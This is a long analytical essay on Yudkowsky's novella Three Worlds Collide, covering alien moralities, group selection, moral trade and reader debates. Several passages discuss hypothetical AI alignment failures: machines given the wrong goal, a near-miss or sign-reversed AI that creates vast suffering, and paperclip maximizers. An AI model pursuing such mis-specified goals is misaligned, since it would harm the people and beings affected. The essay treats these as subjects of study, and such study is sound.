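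The science fiction writer Peter Watts, a former marine biologist, recommended the novella while Yudkowsky was still posting it. His *In Praise of Baby-Eating* compared it to a 1950s first-contact story by a Jonathan Swift who knew game theory. He enjoyed watching the crew struggle to explain why baby-eating is wrong, though they are so sure it is, and he thought the aliens' biology "radically cool". Some of his readers thought the novella less original, and one pointed out that the gas-dwelling aliens in Iain Banks's novel *The Algebraist* also hunt and kill their young.

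Another of Watts's readers held that the Babyeaters were mistaken, arguing that a fair judge would have to understand from the inside what everyone experiences, including the 99 percent who die. Someone replied that it is dangerous to treat one's own baseline as a universal standard, since two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall for a starving man and a hardship for Bill Gates. That is a reasonable warning about comparing degrees of suffering, but it has little force here because the children run away. The Xenopsychologist explains that they have not yet developed adult emotions, and that they play and explore much as human children do. People who side with the children are therefore taking a side in a conflict among Babyeaters, not only imposing a human standard. Still, the judge's verdict would not persuade the adults, who aren't asking what a fair judge would say.

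### Correct heaps of pebbles

Yudkowsky had made much the same point without the horror in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, an August 2008 parable about a species that cares only about building correct heaps of pebbles. Everyone accepts heaps of 23 or 29. A great leader once declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more, but later generations came to feel he was wrong and scattered them. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

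The Pebblesorters have never worked out their own rule, but readers can see that a heap is correct when it has a prime number of pebbles. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are therefore incorrect. The philosopher's display works as an argument because all Pebblesorters are trying to answer the same question, even though none of them can state it. This is why the "Heap Relativists" among them are wrong to say that opinions about heaps just drift with fashion. A human could follow the philosopher's proof and still have no wish to build a heap. The Babyeaters' treatise fails to persuade the crew for a similar reason, regardless of its logic.

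The parable is also about AI. Most Pebblesorters think a superintelligent machine would be far too clever to build a heap of 8, so they throw algorithms together and hope for the best. One reader objected that such a machine would see that they meant primes, and would build the right heaps if its makers told it to make "correct" ones. The reply was that the reader could see this too, but had no intention of spending a lifetime sorting pebbles. The objection works only if the machine's makers succeed in giving it the goal of doing what they mean, and the Pebblesorters in the parable aren't trying to.

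A different reader found the analogy strained, because human morality is much more complicated than a test for primes. The Babyeaters are a better comparison in that respect, because they have love, honour and art, and are hard to mistake for machines with a strange goal. But their victims scream, which makes it harder for readers to separate the philosophical point from their own revulsion.

### One difference or several?

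Yudkowsky's Babyeaters differ from us in more than their view of infanticide. They love the children they eat, and eating them would be no sacrifice if the children didn't count morally. Some early readers still thought the Babyeaters very close to us. One argued that the only real difference was the age at which society starts to count an individual as morally valuable. The commenter orthonormal had hoped for something more foreign, since people are all too familiar with sacrificing individuals for the group.

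The single dimension doesn't fit the rest of the story either. Babyeaters have no forgiveness. They can imagine sparing a wrongdoer only to protect an ally, to gain a puppet, or out of laziness or cowardice. They punish anyone who fails to punish, and although they have given up war, they still execute heretics. A reader asked how a society could last without forgiveness, since two sides that keep retaliating can feud endlessly. Others replied that human feuds continue because people leave survivors, and the Babyeaters left none. The idea of a reasonable mistake later filled part of forgiveness's role, but it protects only those who lacked data.

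The Babyeaters' values are close to human ones but differ in several ways, and these differences all come from one unusual turn in the species' history. A tribe could maintain the culling only by punishing merciful parents, so mercy itself became wrong. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with only boredom removed. A programmer writing out a mind's goals might leave out just one value in this way, but evolved values may be harder to separate. Removing the Babyeaters' wish to eat children would not make them human. They would still be merciless, and would now believe that they themselves deserved punishment. When the Lord Pilot suggests altering their genes so that they have one child at a time, the Xenopsychologist says they would grow up loathing themselves, and that killing them would be kinder.

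### Could the Babyeaters have evolved?

The Xenopsychologist's history depends on group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups that have it outlast groups that don't, even though it harms the individuals who carry it. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* describes how some biologists before 1966 used this idea to argue that predators limit their own breeding to avoid running out of prey. The problem is that if some foxes have fewer cubs, the cubs of foxes that breed more eat the rabbits left over.

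Restraint can spread only if C/B < F, where C is the fitness an animal loses by showing restraint, B is the fitness its neighbours gain, and F is its average relatedness to them. If a fox's restraint means it raises one fewer cub and its neighbours raise four more, F has to be above one quarter, which is about the relatedness of half-siblings. A fox's neighbours are usually much more distant relatives than that. Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which altruists give up 3 percent of their fitness and an all-altruist group is twice as fit as a selfish one. Altruists survive alongside selfish animals in groups of 25, but disappear in groups of 50, or if they have to give up 6 percent.

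A parent that spares its children normally gains by it, but not if the tribe kills the parent as punishment. Yudkowsky had written in the 2007 essay that evolved enforcement could "change the game entirely", and the Babyeaters are his example of how it might.

The same essay describes a laboratory experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly bred from the groups of flour beetles with the fewest adults. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, a later paper, reports that after nine rounds these groups averaged 20 beetles, compared with 178 in groups that Wade had selected for large size. The beetles in the small groups had taken to eating eggs and larvae, especially female ones, rather than restraining their breeding.

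This supports part of the story. Selection between groups can have large effects, and it can favour eating the young over having fewer of them. According to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Wade's student Charles Goodnight reviewed the laboratory experiments and found that group selection had been effective in every one. But experimenters can make selection between groups as strong as they like, and it is usually weaker in nature. The beetles also aren't a close match for the Babyeaters, who sacrifice their own children. In Yudkowsky's explanation, the beetles ate other beetles' offspring, which gives an individual a meal and removes its children's rivals.

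Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, disputed the evolutionary explanation in the comments on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the novella's first chapter. He asked why each family didn't keep its own pen. Many animals selectively feed their own young, and a parent that favours its own children must already be able to recognise them. Separate pens would be much simpler to evolve than instincts for enforcing impartial slaughter.

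Yudkowsky replied that he had needed baby-eating aliens for his story, so he "wrote the bottom line first" and then added an explanation. He thought it would be cheating to describe something evolution could not produce, but as far as he knew the Babyeaters were possible. He mentioned the laboratory cannibalism and said he believed the point he was using the aliens to make. Past a certain depth, he said, readers should invoke the "MST3K Mantra", a television comedy's joking reminder that it's just a show.

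This admission is striking because Yudkowsky accused the group selectionists of the same thing in his 2007 essay. They began with a picture of nature in harmony and then looked for reasons to believe it. A novelist can work that way as long as nobody treats the result as a prediction, and Yudkowsky said he was not sure he should ever give his rationalization any real credence.

Shulman at first conceded that the story might contain no contradiction, only a "probabilistic surprise". He then argued that the common pen would not last even on the story's own terms. He imagined a tribe whose members put 90 percent of their effort into having children and 10 percent into food, so that they had 5,000 children and could feed only 30. If a new gene led some members to punish anyone who contributed too little food, the tribe would raise far more children and defeat its neighbours, and there would soon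 be hardly any surplus children to eat.

Yudkowsky's main answer was that producing young infants takes very little effort compared with feeding them as they grow. Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this difference, assuming that the numbers of infants born and children fed each rise in proportion to the effort spent on them.

| | Shulman's example | If infants are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on having 5,000 infants | 90% | 10% |
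| Effort spent on food | 10% | 90% |
| Children the tribe can feed | 30 | 270 |
| Children it could feed if it had no surplus infants | about 285 | about 298 |

In Shulman's example, a tribe that stopped wasting resources on surplus infants would raise more than nine times as many children. If infants need few resources, the gain would be only about 10 percent, and culling might offset some of that by removing the weak and the slow-witted. Shulman doubted that infants could need so little, because the victims in the recordings are large enough to see beside the adults. And if a full-sized mind fits into a small body that needs so few resources, it is hard to see why the adults didn't stay small too.

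Shulman also complained more broadly that very improbable beings "don't make for good warnings about the precious moral miracle of human values". He suspected that evolution often leads to moralities at least as abhorrent as the Babyeaters', and was irritated that Yudkowsky had not chosen a likelier and nastier one, perhaps by extrapolating from something common on Earth. Yudkowsky twice asked him to name one, but Shulman did not do so in that discussion. Yudkowsky added that he had not wanted a more abhorrent species, because if the Babyeaters were orcs, nobody would have to think about what to do with them.

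Shulman's complaint is stronger against some uses of the story than others, as he partly acknowledged. Yudkowsky needs the Babyeaters only to be possible to show that an intelligent, honourable species could answer a different question from ours. Readers who already accept that they are possible can ignore how they evolved. But a cosmopolitan optimist who expects most aliens to be pleasant could agree that Babyeaters are possible and still expect pleasant ones. That reader would need a likely example to change their mind. The implausible evolution matters less if the story is read as a warning about AI, since natural selection would not give a machine its goals, but then the story doesn't show which goals a machine would be likely to have.

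### Babyeaters or paperclips?

During the exchange, Shulman said that the Babyeaters were not that bad and that he would prefer a Babyeater world to one of paperclips. Yudkowsky asked whether he still thought so after reading about children slowly dying in their parents' stomachs. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "take the paperclips," provided the paperclip maximizer wasn't running simulations of conscious beings.

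Another commenter, Richard Hollerith, proposed what he considered a worse version of the empty universe. Paperclips might evolve into something interesting after billions of years, so he asked about an AI that drops all the matter it can reach into enormous black holes, from which nothing interesting could ever come. Yudkowsky answered that of course he would choose the black holes. This shocked Hollerith, who thought suffering was unimportant because it is only subjective and temporary, whereas the black holes would permanently destroy the universe's potential.

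A commenter called Unknown also preferred the Babyeaters, and would even rather be one than have either empty universe. Unknown took this as evidence that human morality is less unified than Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky could reply that such disagreements might disappear if people knew more and thought faster. He gave about an 80 percent chance that Hollerith would change his mind under most reasonable versions of that test. Hollerith complained that Yudkowsky had made the number up. A commenter named Anna distrusted her first impression because she found it hard to grasp the aliens' suffering or the richness of their lives as more than a statistic.

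In the novella, the Lord Pilot says that every year the Babyeaters kill ten times as many children as there are adults, and the engineer says that each child takes about a month to die. At any moment, about five children are dying for every six adults. One way to judge the Babyeater universe is to add up good and bad experiences, leaving out the children still in the pens. By that measure, it is better than an empty universe only if an adult's ordinary day is more than five sixths as good as a day of slow digestion is bad. Very few people would think it is. To prefer the Babyeater universe, someone would probably have to value something besides the sum of experiences, such as the aliens' art and science, or the chance that they will one day change.

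A later reader challenged Yudkowsky's view with a hypothetical. Suppose he would also choose paperclips over a universe containing both humans and Babyeaters, the Babyeater captain feels the same way about sharing a universe with us, and each knows what the other prefers. The reader asked whether Yudkowsky would then press a button to exterminate humanity. Each captain would seem to have a reason to destroy their own species if the other did the same. But Yudkowsky had compared paperclips only with a Babyeater universe, and he could hold that human lives would make a shared universe better than paperclips.

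His choice goes further than *Value is Fragile*, where a future that narrowly misses human values can be worth as little as the paperclips. He considers the Babyeaters' future worse than the paperclips, even though they have a good deal in common with us.

### When a near miss is worse than a complete one

Later writers on AI developed this idea without aliens. Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) lists near misses as one of three ways AI could lead to great suffering, alongside AI that people control but use badly and AI that nobody controls. It suggests that avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier than getting everything right.

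Brian Tomasik explains the mechanism in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. An AI designed to make paperclips has no particular reason to create anything that can feel. An AI that almost shares human values may fill the universe with minds, because humans value minds, but get something wrong about them. In one of his examples, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI has a slightly mistaken idea of a happy mind and creates vast numbers of depressed and anxious ones. In another, which he calls a toy example, the AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it works to make everything as bad as possible. With this kind of error, a more accurate description leads to a worse result.

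Tomasik uses rough arithmetic to show why this could matter even if it is very unlikely. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI with the goal of minimizing suffering can then remove at most that millionth, while the same AI with its goal reversed would add nearly all the rest. If the chance of a reversal is more than about one in a million, giving the AI this goal does more harm than good on average. The millionth is only an illustration, and Tomasik says he has no settled view on whether concern for suffering backfires.

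Tomasik also argues that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as people do more research on aligning AI with human values. With no research, an AI's values would be nowhere near human ones, and with perfect research they would match exactly. Whether a little more research reduces the risk therefore depends on whether we have passed the peak.

One reply to this kind of argument compares building an AI to throwing a dart at a board where the bullseye is worth a great deal, parts of the area around it have large negative scores, and missing the board scores zero. If people would otherwise miss the board, improving their aim could be dangerous. But the person who proposed the comparison expected AI developers to hit the board easily, because they will try to build machines with a human-like notion of suffering, so better aim should help. The other person in the discussion was not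 convinced, because an AI closer to the bullseye might also want to create many more beings who could suffer.

An AI with values far from ours might also produce a future with negative value rather than none. Tomasik points out that a paperclip maximizer might simulate animals or people in agony if that helped it make paperclips, whereas an AI with nearly human values might avoid the worst torture. Yudkowsky's proviso about conscious simulations was meant to exclude this case. Without it, his choice between Babyeaters and paperclips would depend on what the paperclip maximizer needed to compute.

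The Babyeaters fit Tomasik's general mechanism better than either of his examples does. They see nothing wrong with their goals, and an AI that served the adults perfectly would continue the culling forever. Leighton and Veldran (2026) raise a similar worry about humans in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, arguing that an AI faithfully aligned with our present values could make our moral blind spots permanent.

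## The Super Happy People: a species that has abolished pain

While the crew of the *Impossible Possible World* are reading the Babyeaters' treatise, a third ship arrives. Its crew are far more advanced than either species, and they find human life about as hard to tolerate as humans find the Babyeaters'. Their ship looks like a blob covered in tentacles and needs no shields against the nova's radiation. They already know English because the Babyeaters have sent them everything the humans sent the Babyeaters. They greet the humans by saying that they love them, want them to be super happy and would like to have sex. With the greeting they send a pornographic film featuring tentacles, which they made in seconds. Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, described this as "the use of tentacle porn as a handshaking protocol".

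### A simple kind of sympathy

The joke has a biological explanation. Humans store genes in DNA and think with neurons, but the Superhappies use one system for both, so they exchange thoughts when they have sex. The Xenopsychologist guesses that this was their only way of communicating even before they were intelligent. The translator has no word for the feeling that goes with it, their nearest equivalent of love, and calls it "untranslatable 2". Their envoy weeps when he learns that humans can't have it.

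The crew estimate, from the delays in their replies, that the Super Happy People think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans. The aliens may also pass on skills through sex, in which case each of them could have the knowledge of all their greatest scientists. They have abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict, and have no crime or war. Childbirth is their greatest pleasure, so they prolong it. They never say anything they don't believe, which rules out modesty, jokes and fiction as well as lies.

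The Super Happy People still feel some distress, because they feel what others feel. News of the Babyeater children incapacitates the crew, who retreat to the ship's Pleasuring Center and leave three "kiritsugu" in command. The kiritsugu model their thinking on early Superhappies who gave up happiness and suppressed their emotions to become perfectly skilled at helping others, until the rest of the species forced them back to normal. One of the three, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, negotiates with Akon.

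Akon thinks the Superhappies are inconsistent, because if they hurt when others hurt, they must also believe that pain is sometimes better than pleasure. Their speaker replies that they have a general ability to feel what others feel, which she calls "the simple, compact relation". They never made an exception for pain, because they didn't expect to meet a species that had reached the stars and still suffered. If they met one they couldn't repair, they would edit their sympathy so that they felt an urge to relieve the pain without sharing it.

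Most people would not edit themselves so readily. If someone offered to stop feeling sad about a dying friend and keep only the urge to call a doctor, they would seem to have lost part of the friendship. The Lady 3rd seems to see sympathy as a way to get people helped. In comments on a later chapter, Yudkowsky said that the Superhappies also don't share humans' attachment to their current personalities or to individual choice. As far as the Superhappies could understand, they were offering humanity a good deal.

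### The argument from children

The Lady 3rd asks humanity to get rid of its suffering, which her own people feel too. Akon protests that humans have chosen to live this way. She answers that choice matters less to her species than to his, and that human children haven't chosen it. Adults, she argues, have complicated theories about why pain is worth having, but a child in pain only calls for it to stop. She says her species will end that pain even if it takes 65,536 ships.

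Akon can't dismiss the argument, because the crew have just used it against the Babyeaters, whose adults believe in eating children and whose children run away. He later asks the Confessor why humans only partly numb the area when a ten-year-old is screaming with a broken finger. The Confessor reminds him that neither alien species is asking the question humans ask when they say "should", so their disapproval is no evidence that humanity went wrong. Akon already knows this theory, and it doesn't help him. He has a point, because the Lady 3rd also appeals to something humans do care about, which is children in pain. The Babyeaters' treatise failed because it appealed to values humans don't have.

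Still, the two cases differ, because about 99 in 100 Babyeater children die and never get the chance to agree with their parents, while a child with a broken finger will grow up and can decide whether the pain was worth it. But the surviving Babyeaters also approve of their upbringing, so an adult's approval may not prove much. The child is also asking for this pain to stop, not to lose the ability to feel pain.

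A reader of *Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, the chapter in which the Lady 3rd sets out her terms, proposed turning pain off by default and letting anyone who decided it was worth having switch it on. This would answer everything she says about children and leave adults free to live by their theories. She asks for more than this, so the children can't be her only reason. In LessWrong's 2013 rerun of *Three Worlds Decide*, another reader noticed that she ignores adults' preferences while accusing them of ignoring their children's.

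### The terms of the offer

The Lady 3rd proposes to "combine and compromise the utility functions" of all three species until the result is good enough for each. Each species would change and get something in return.

| Species | What it would have to accept | What it would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating children only before they become conscious; losing bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Two more species that eat their infants; a Superhappy civilization with art and humour |
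| Humans | Losing bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles; having extra infants and eating most of them before they become conscious | An end to the suffering of Babyeater children; untranslatable 2; a Superhappy civilization with art and humour |
| Superhappies | Eating infants in the same way; seeking pleasure in more complex ways, if the total does not fall much; learning to make art and jokes, but not to lie | An end to the suffering of both other species; sex with humans, using mechanical aids |

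The Babyeaters turn this down, and the Superhappies destroy their ship and prepare to change the species by force. Several readers thought this was a betrayal, since the Babyeater ship had attacked nobody. Yudkowsky replied that the Superhappies saw the refusal as the betrayal, because they had already offered to cooperate.

One reader argued that the refusal proved the offer unfair, because fair-minded Babyeaters would never have proposed it if they had been stronger. Another called the terms absurdly one-sided, because humans and Babyeaters would give up their identities in exchange for jokes and art worth almost nothing to them. A reader also suggested that humans don't need the Superhappies to change at all, so Akon might have offered to let them stay as they were if humans could give up only bodily pain and the worst anxiety and depression.

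The terms offered to the Babyeaters illustrate the fragility of value better than those offered to the humans. The Babyeaters' children would still run, scream and make simple objections, but without being conscious, so the hunt would look almost the same. To a Babyeater, though, the whole point of the hunt is that parents overcome their love for a child who can suffer, and eating something that feels nothing is no sacrifice. Yudkowsky never gives the Babyeaters' reasons for refusing, but this would be a good one. By changing a single feature, the Superhappies would take away most of the practice's value to the Babyeaters. Human readers can see this and still feel relieved that the children would no longer suffer.

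Readers also argued about whether such a change would kill the people it was done to. Dmitriy Kropivnitskiy compared it to a lobotomy. If he no longer existed afterward, he wrote, it would be murder, and doing it to a whole species would be genocide. Another reader asked him whether he would also count the change as a birth. A reader called Chris agreed with Kropivnitskiy that a large enough change to a mind amounts to killing. But he thought the Superhappies could reform Babyeater society without killing anyone, by altering only children who were not yet conscious and keeping them apart from the unaltered adults.

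### One blended culture, or separate galaxies?

An exasperated reader asked why the species couldn't just leave each other alone. Some invented numbers help compare that option with the Lady 3rd's plan.

Suppose humans and Superhappies have 100 galaxies between them. Each species values a galaxy run its own way at 1 and a galaxy run the other's way at 0. If they divide the galaxies equally, each gets 50. If they spread one blended culture everywhere, each gets 100 × q, where q is the value of a blended galaxy by that species' standards. Blending is therefore better for a species only if its q is more than one half. If q is 0.8 for both, each gets 80 from blending instead of 50, but if q is 0.05, each gets only 5. With three species sharing the galaxies equally, q would only have to exceed one third for blending to be better.

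If human value is fragile, q is small, because a blend that drops an important human value is a near miss. Someone who thinks that the parts of value add up would expect a higher q. Yudkowsky doesn't think that every omission destroys most of the value, so q depends on whether people can lose pain, embarrassment and heartbreak without losing most of the rest. He had admitted in *Serious Stories* that he did not know whether they could.

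The two species are also unlikely to have the same q. The Superhappies have insisted that their total pleasure must not fall much, so the blend should be worth nearly as much to them as their present life. They can learn to make jokes and lose little. Humans have more to lose if their values have many parts that depend on each other. One species can therefore lose far more than the other, even when the changes they make look equally large.

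Repeated blending would erode even the Superhappies' own values. A reader wondered what would happen if they kept meeting species that changed them in the same direction. If each newcomer's values got equal weight with the existing blend, the original Superhappy values would have a half share after one merger and less than a thousandth after ten. Another reader thought universal agreement would be bad even for those who won the argument. If everyone were persuaded to wear blue jeans, drink Coke and listen to rock and roll, their grandchildren would enjoy the world less, even if they still loved all three.

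The apparent case for dividing the galaxies assumes that nobody minds what happens in anyone else's, but the Superhappies do. Suppose each galaxy in which humans still suffer counts as −c for them. Dividing is then worth 50 − 50c to the Superhappies, and they prefer the blend whenever q is greater than (1 − c)/2. If c is 0.8, they prefer it when q is above 0.1. If c is 1, the pain in the human half cancels out all the happiness in theirs, so they prefer any blend with a positive value.

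Humans have no such complaint about the Superhappies, whose civilization the Confessor says "is not hateful to us, whatever we are to them". So humans would rather keep the species separate, while the Superhappies would rather blend them. Both find it harder to leave the Babyeaters alone, since neither can ignore the children they eat. The Babyeaters might not leave the others alone either, because a few of their stories portray species that spare their children as monsters that must be exterminated.

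### Trading with people whose morals differ

A third possibility is that each species keeps its own territory and gives the others something in return for stopping whatever it finds hardest to bear. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this kind of exchange a moral trade. People with different moral views exchange things so that both think the world is better or that they have met their obligations more fully. In an example from Effective Altruism Concepts' *Moral trade*, Greg cares strongly about vegetarianism and Paul about poverty. Paul stops eating meat, and in return Greg gives 1 percent of his income to an anti-poverty charity, without either having to change his mind about what matters.

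Humans and Superhappies could try something similar. Suppose c is 1, and the blend is worth 0.05 per galaxy to humans and 0.9 to Superhappies. Humans could offer to end pain for their children but not for adults. A human galaxy would then be slightly worse by human standards, at 0.9, but much more tolerable to the Superhappies, at −0.2. In return, the Superhappies would give up ten of their galaxies.

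| Arrangement | Worth to humans | Worth to Superhappies |
|---|---|---|
| Divide equally and change nothing | 50 | 0 |
| Spread the blend everywhere | 5 | 90 |
| Humans take 60 galaxies and end their children's pain | 54 | 28 |

Both species prefer the trade to simply dividing. But the Superhappies like the blend even more, and they are strong enough to impose it.

The usual idea of merging utility functions doesn't settle the matter. Caspar Oesterheld, in a paper on cooperation between civilizations too far apart to meet, argues that they gain most from trade if everyone maximizes the same impartially weighted sum of all their utility functions. In the table, the plain totals are 50, 95 and 82, so the blend scores highest even though humans get only 5. If human points count double, the totals become 100, 100 and 136, and the trade scores highest. Johannes Treutlein, commenting on the Effective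 Altruism Forum, points out that adding up utility functions means nothing until someone chooses a scale for each, and that, depending on the scales, the result can leave a party worse off than having no deal.

Oesterheld's proposal also lets the civilizations keep their own values while acting on the combined score. The Lady 3rd would change the values themselves, and everyone would presumably be pleased with the result afterward. This raises the question Hanson asked about Stephen Grass, whether to trust the judgment a person makes before the change or the one they make after it.

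How good the Lady 3rd's offer is for humans depends on what happens without a deal. They would lose 45 of their 50 points compared with being left alone, but the offer is generous if she would otherwise change them by force and give nothing in return. When the Lord Pilot says no, the Xenopsychologist observes that refusing did not seem to be an option.

*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, examines similar bargains among future people. It compares humanity to a ship looking for a small, distant island, which stands for a future that achieves most of what is possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely way to reach it is for some people to arrive at the right moral view and then trade or compromise with the rest. The island is small because only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable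 value, as an earlier essay in the series argued. This is close to the fragility claim, but Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that it doesn't mean good futures must be rare. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because people design them to fly. By the same reasoning, q could be high if humans helped design the blend instead of receiving a finished one.

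Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that threats could wipe out the gains from trade. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that humans could threaten to hurt themselves unless the Superhappies improved their terms. This would work only because the Superhappies care about human pain, and the more they cared, the more they would have to concede. Editing their sympathy would not protect them, because they would still have the urge to prevent the pain. Concern for what happens in other people's territory makes both moral trade and this kind of blackmail possible.

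People who think about the long-term future have a version of this disagreement. According to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), some of them hold that a great future must be recognisably human in its values, and that one run by AI successors might lack what we care about even if nothing in it were offensive. Others believe a great future has to be radically different from humanity today. The thread raises the possibility of a trade between the two groups.

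### Readers who would join them

Many readers found the Superhappies' way of life appealing. When the Confessor asks Akon whether he would prefer a life free of pain and sorrow, having sex all day long, Akon answers, "Not... really." The commenter brian 2 thought that he quite possibly would. He wrote that the Superhappies were not wireheads, because they were exploring the universe and learning while being super happy, and added, "I could go for that."

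All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a storytelling wiki, develops this into an objection to the whole novella. It argues that wireheading seems pathetic because people want to keep their friends, make new things and find out about the world, and a creature pressing a lever for pleasure does none of these. But the Superhappies do all of them. They came to the nova out of the same curiosity as the humans, were delighted to meet somebody new, and have better technology. Adapting a contrast from John Stuart Mill, the page accepts that someone might rather be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, but objects that Yudkowsky has given his characters a choice between Socrates dissatisfied and Archimedes satisfied.

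Yudkowsky gives part of an answer in *Value is Fragile*, where he argues that any capable agent will explore as a means to something else. The Superhappies may have crossed space only because they hoped to find new partners for untranslatable 2. If so, their discoveries don't show that they value discovery for its own sake, and they might stop exploring once they had met everyone. Their pleasures do seem simple, since they offer to seek more complex ones as a concession. Their affection for each other is harder to explain away. They also have no fiction or humour, a real loss by human standards, but they are willing to acquire humour.

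The objection is therefore serious if the Superhappies are supposed to warn readers about simple goals. If a species with much simpler values than ours has built a civilization that many thoughtful people would happily join, human value may not be so fragile. Yudkowsky did not make them repulsive beyond the first few pages, and the Confessor tells Akon that humanity nearly took the same path. A reader in the 2013 rerun noticed that the Superhappies seemed to be a desirable future and guessed that this was meant to soften the blow. Some of their appeal may come from the comparison with the Babyeaters, just as readers of "Failed Utopia #4-2" compared its world with the present instead of with something better.

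### Pearce's case for abolishing suffering

The Lady 3rd's real-world counterpart is the philosopher David Pearce, whose proposal to abolish suffering Yudkowsky had discussed in *Serious Stories*. Yudkowsky preferred there to keep broken legs and broken hearts, both of which the Lady 3rd's terms would eliminate.

Pearce applies his argument to animals as well as people. Quoted on the site Quotewise, he says that humans must recognise their responsibility for the suffering of wild animals before any serious debate about it can begin. Two of Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about this issue. One asked why anybody should care about crystalline beasts, given that nobody wants to make lions eat vegetables. The other replied "I do" and gave the reason that pain is painful for beasts too.

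The most practical objection to abolishing pain is that it protects us from harm. Pearce answers that creatures could respond to differences in well-being instead, with injury feeling less wonderful than safety. Readers discussing Gwern Branwen's essay *Pain Is the Only School-Teacher* considered a numerical version of this idea, in which a scale of feelings from −1 to 1 is moved up to run from 0 to 2. One reader took Branwen's answer to be that creatures would not reliably avoid the lower pleasures and might even burn themselves to enjoy the climb back up. But the climb is just as large on the old scale, and few people burn themselves for the relief. The objection works only if pain commands attention in a way that a smaller pleasure can't, which may well be true of humans as they are now. In the novella, however, the Superhappies who share the children's pain become useless, while the kiritsugu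 carry on.

Other critics think that suffering has a value of its own. Joelle Renstrom, in *It's the End of the World as We Know It*, calls it egotistical to assume that suffering is undesirable and worthless for everybody, or that scientists have the right to modify other sentient creatures. She also expects the technology to cost trillions and reach only the wealthy. The objection about cost doesn't apply to the Superhappies, who would give the treatment to everyone, but the objection about rights is much stronger because they would impose it on people who don't want it. The Ethics Centre, writing about *Pluribus*, a television series in which a contented hive mind takes over most of humanity, argues that happiness is what people feel after overcoming hardship and achieving their goals. This is a good reason to keep difficulty in the world but a weaker reason to keep pain, because people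 can fail at something difficult without being in agony. The Superhappy envoy, for example, has searched for love among the stars and not found it.

Pearce differs from the Lady 3rd most clearly on consent. He says that any change in pain tolerance across the human species will depend on whether prospective parents are willing to screen embryos for it. Nobody alive would have to become a different person, so Kropivnitskiy's charge of murder would not apply. The children would have no more say than they do now, but someone always chooses for a child who does not yet exist, even when parents leave the genes for pain alone. Some parents would surely refuse the screening. Pearce's method would leave their children able to feel pain, whereas the Lady 3rd has promised to send ships for such children.

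## The future humans and the two endings of Three Worlds Collide

The humans who have to answer the Lady 3rd have themselves moved far from present-day morals. Yudkowsky shows how far in *Interlude with the Confessor*, the novella's fourth chapter, just before the crew hear her terms. An exhausted Akon privately asks the Ship's Confessor whether humanity went wrong by keeping pain. The Confessor is about five hundred years old, one of the fewer than one in a million people born before anti-aging drugs and star travel. He was a thief and drug dealer then, and saw how little the police investigated when someone beat his brother almost to death.

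### A law the old could not accept

The Confessor asks whether Akon knows that non-consensual sex was once illegal. Akon has heard of "the Prohibition" and thinks it must have been boring, since a man could tease a woman knowing that she couldn't legally force him to have sex. The Confessor then tells him something the public doesn't know. When the young legalised rape, the people who remembered the old world thought the future had gone wrong. They still controlled a large share of the capital, and they nearly tried to overthrow the government.

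Akon assumes they were prudes, and asks how much the Confessor lost betting on whatever disaster he had expected. The Confessor says it was "a memory of disaster" and that no words could explain it, but he doesn't want the law back. He concludes that people like him are too cautious to steer humanity, which is why many of them became Confessors, who may advise but not lead.

The scene follows Yudkowsky's advice in *Eutopia is Scary* that a better future should shock us. It also prepares readers for the aliens' offer. One reader thought it showed that people had already altered one human value, and that this change was meant to be abhorrent for the same reasons as letting the Superhappies alter more.

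The passage dominated the comments. One reader wished Yudkowsky had thought about rape as a means of torturing and dominating women before casually mentioning it in a badly explained line. Another commenter, Sullivan, predicted that many women would be too uncomfortable to treat the example as a pure hypothetical, and that the typical male geek would not have this problem as much. He had seen several thought experiments like this, but never one by a man that worked the other way round. A later reader called the example problematic because many of the changes that offended past generations had given people more rights. Someone else asked how the law would work in practice, including whether you could stop a person from getting anywhere by accosting them in the hallway, and what would happen if a hundred people wanted the same partner at once.

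In a note at the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky says that continuing after someone says no is rape, unless the people involved have agreed on a safeword, and that he supports drawing the line there. In the comments he explained that he imagined "the boundaries of consent have been redrawn in different places" rather than removed. People in Akon's society would still share some things only with those they chose, and "no" would still mean no in some situations. An unwanted kiss might be a serious violation for them, but without the threat of injury and death that rape carries today. He admitted that none of this was in the story. He also confessed to a hidden motive. He had an entirely different story in mind, and seems to have been testing how readers would react. When MinibearRex (2013) reran the chapter on LessWrong, the only comment came from a reader called Edmund, who asked whether Yudkowsky's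 thinking about consent had changed.

### A lost value or a moved boundary?

The passage is awkward for the claim that value is fragile. The Confessor tells Akon's generation that they are "the world that we wanted to create", although they have dropped one of our firmest norms. If they really have stopped caring about consent, then a future can lose something that important and still be very good. This wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, who doesn't claim that every value is indispensable, but most people would probably rank consent among the values we can least do without.

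If the boundaries have only moved, as Yudkowsky says, his humans have lost much less, and the passage hardly tests the fragility claim. In that case, it shows how badly someone can misjudge a change from outside. The Confessor's generation nearly started a rebellion over what turned out to be different customs, and the crew might be making the same mistake about the Superhappies. This reading also makes the scene less shocking. When one reader suggested that women in the story might have a perfect defence against attack, another replied that he was trying too hard to make the law acceptable.

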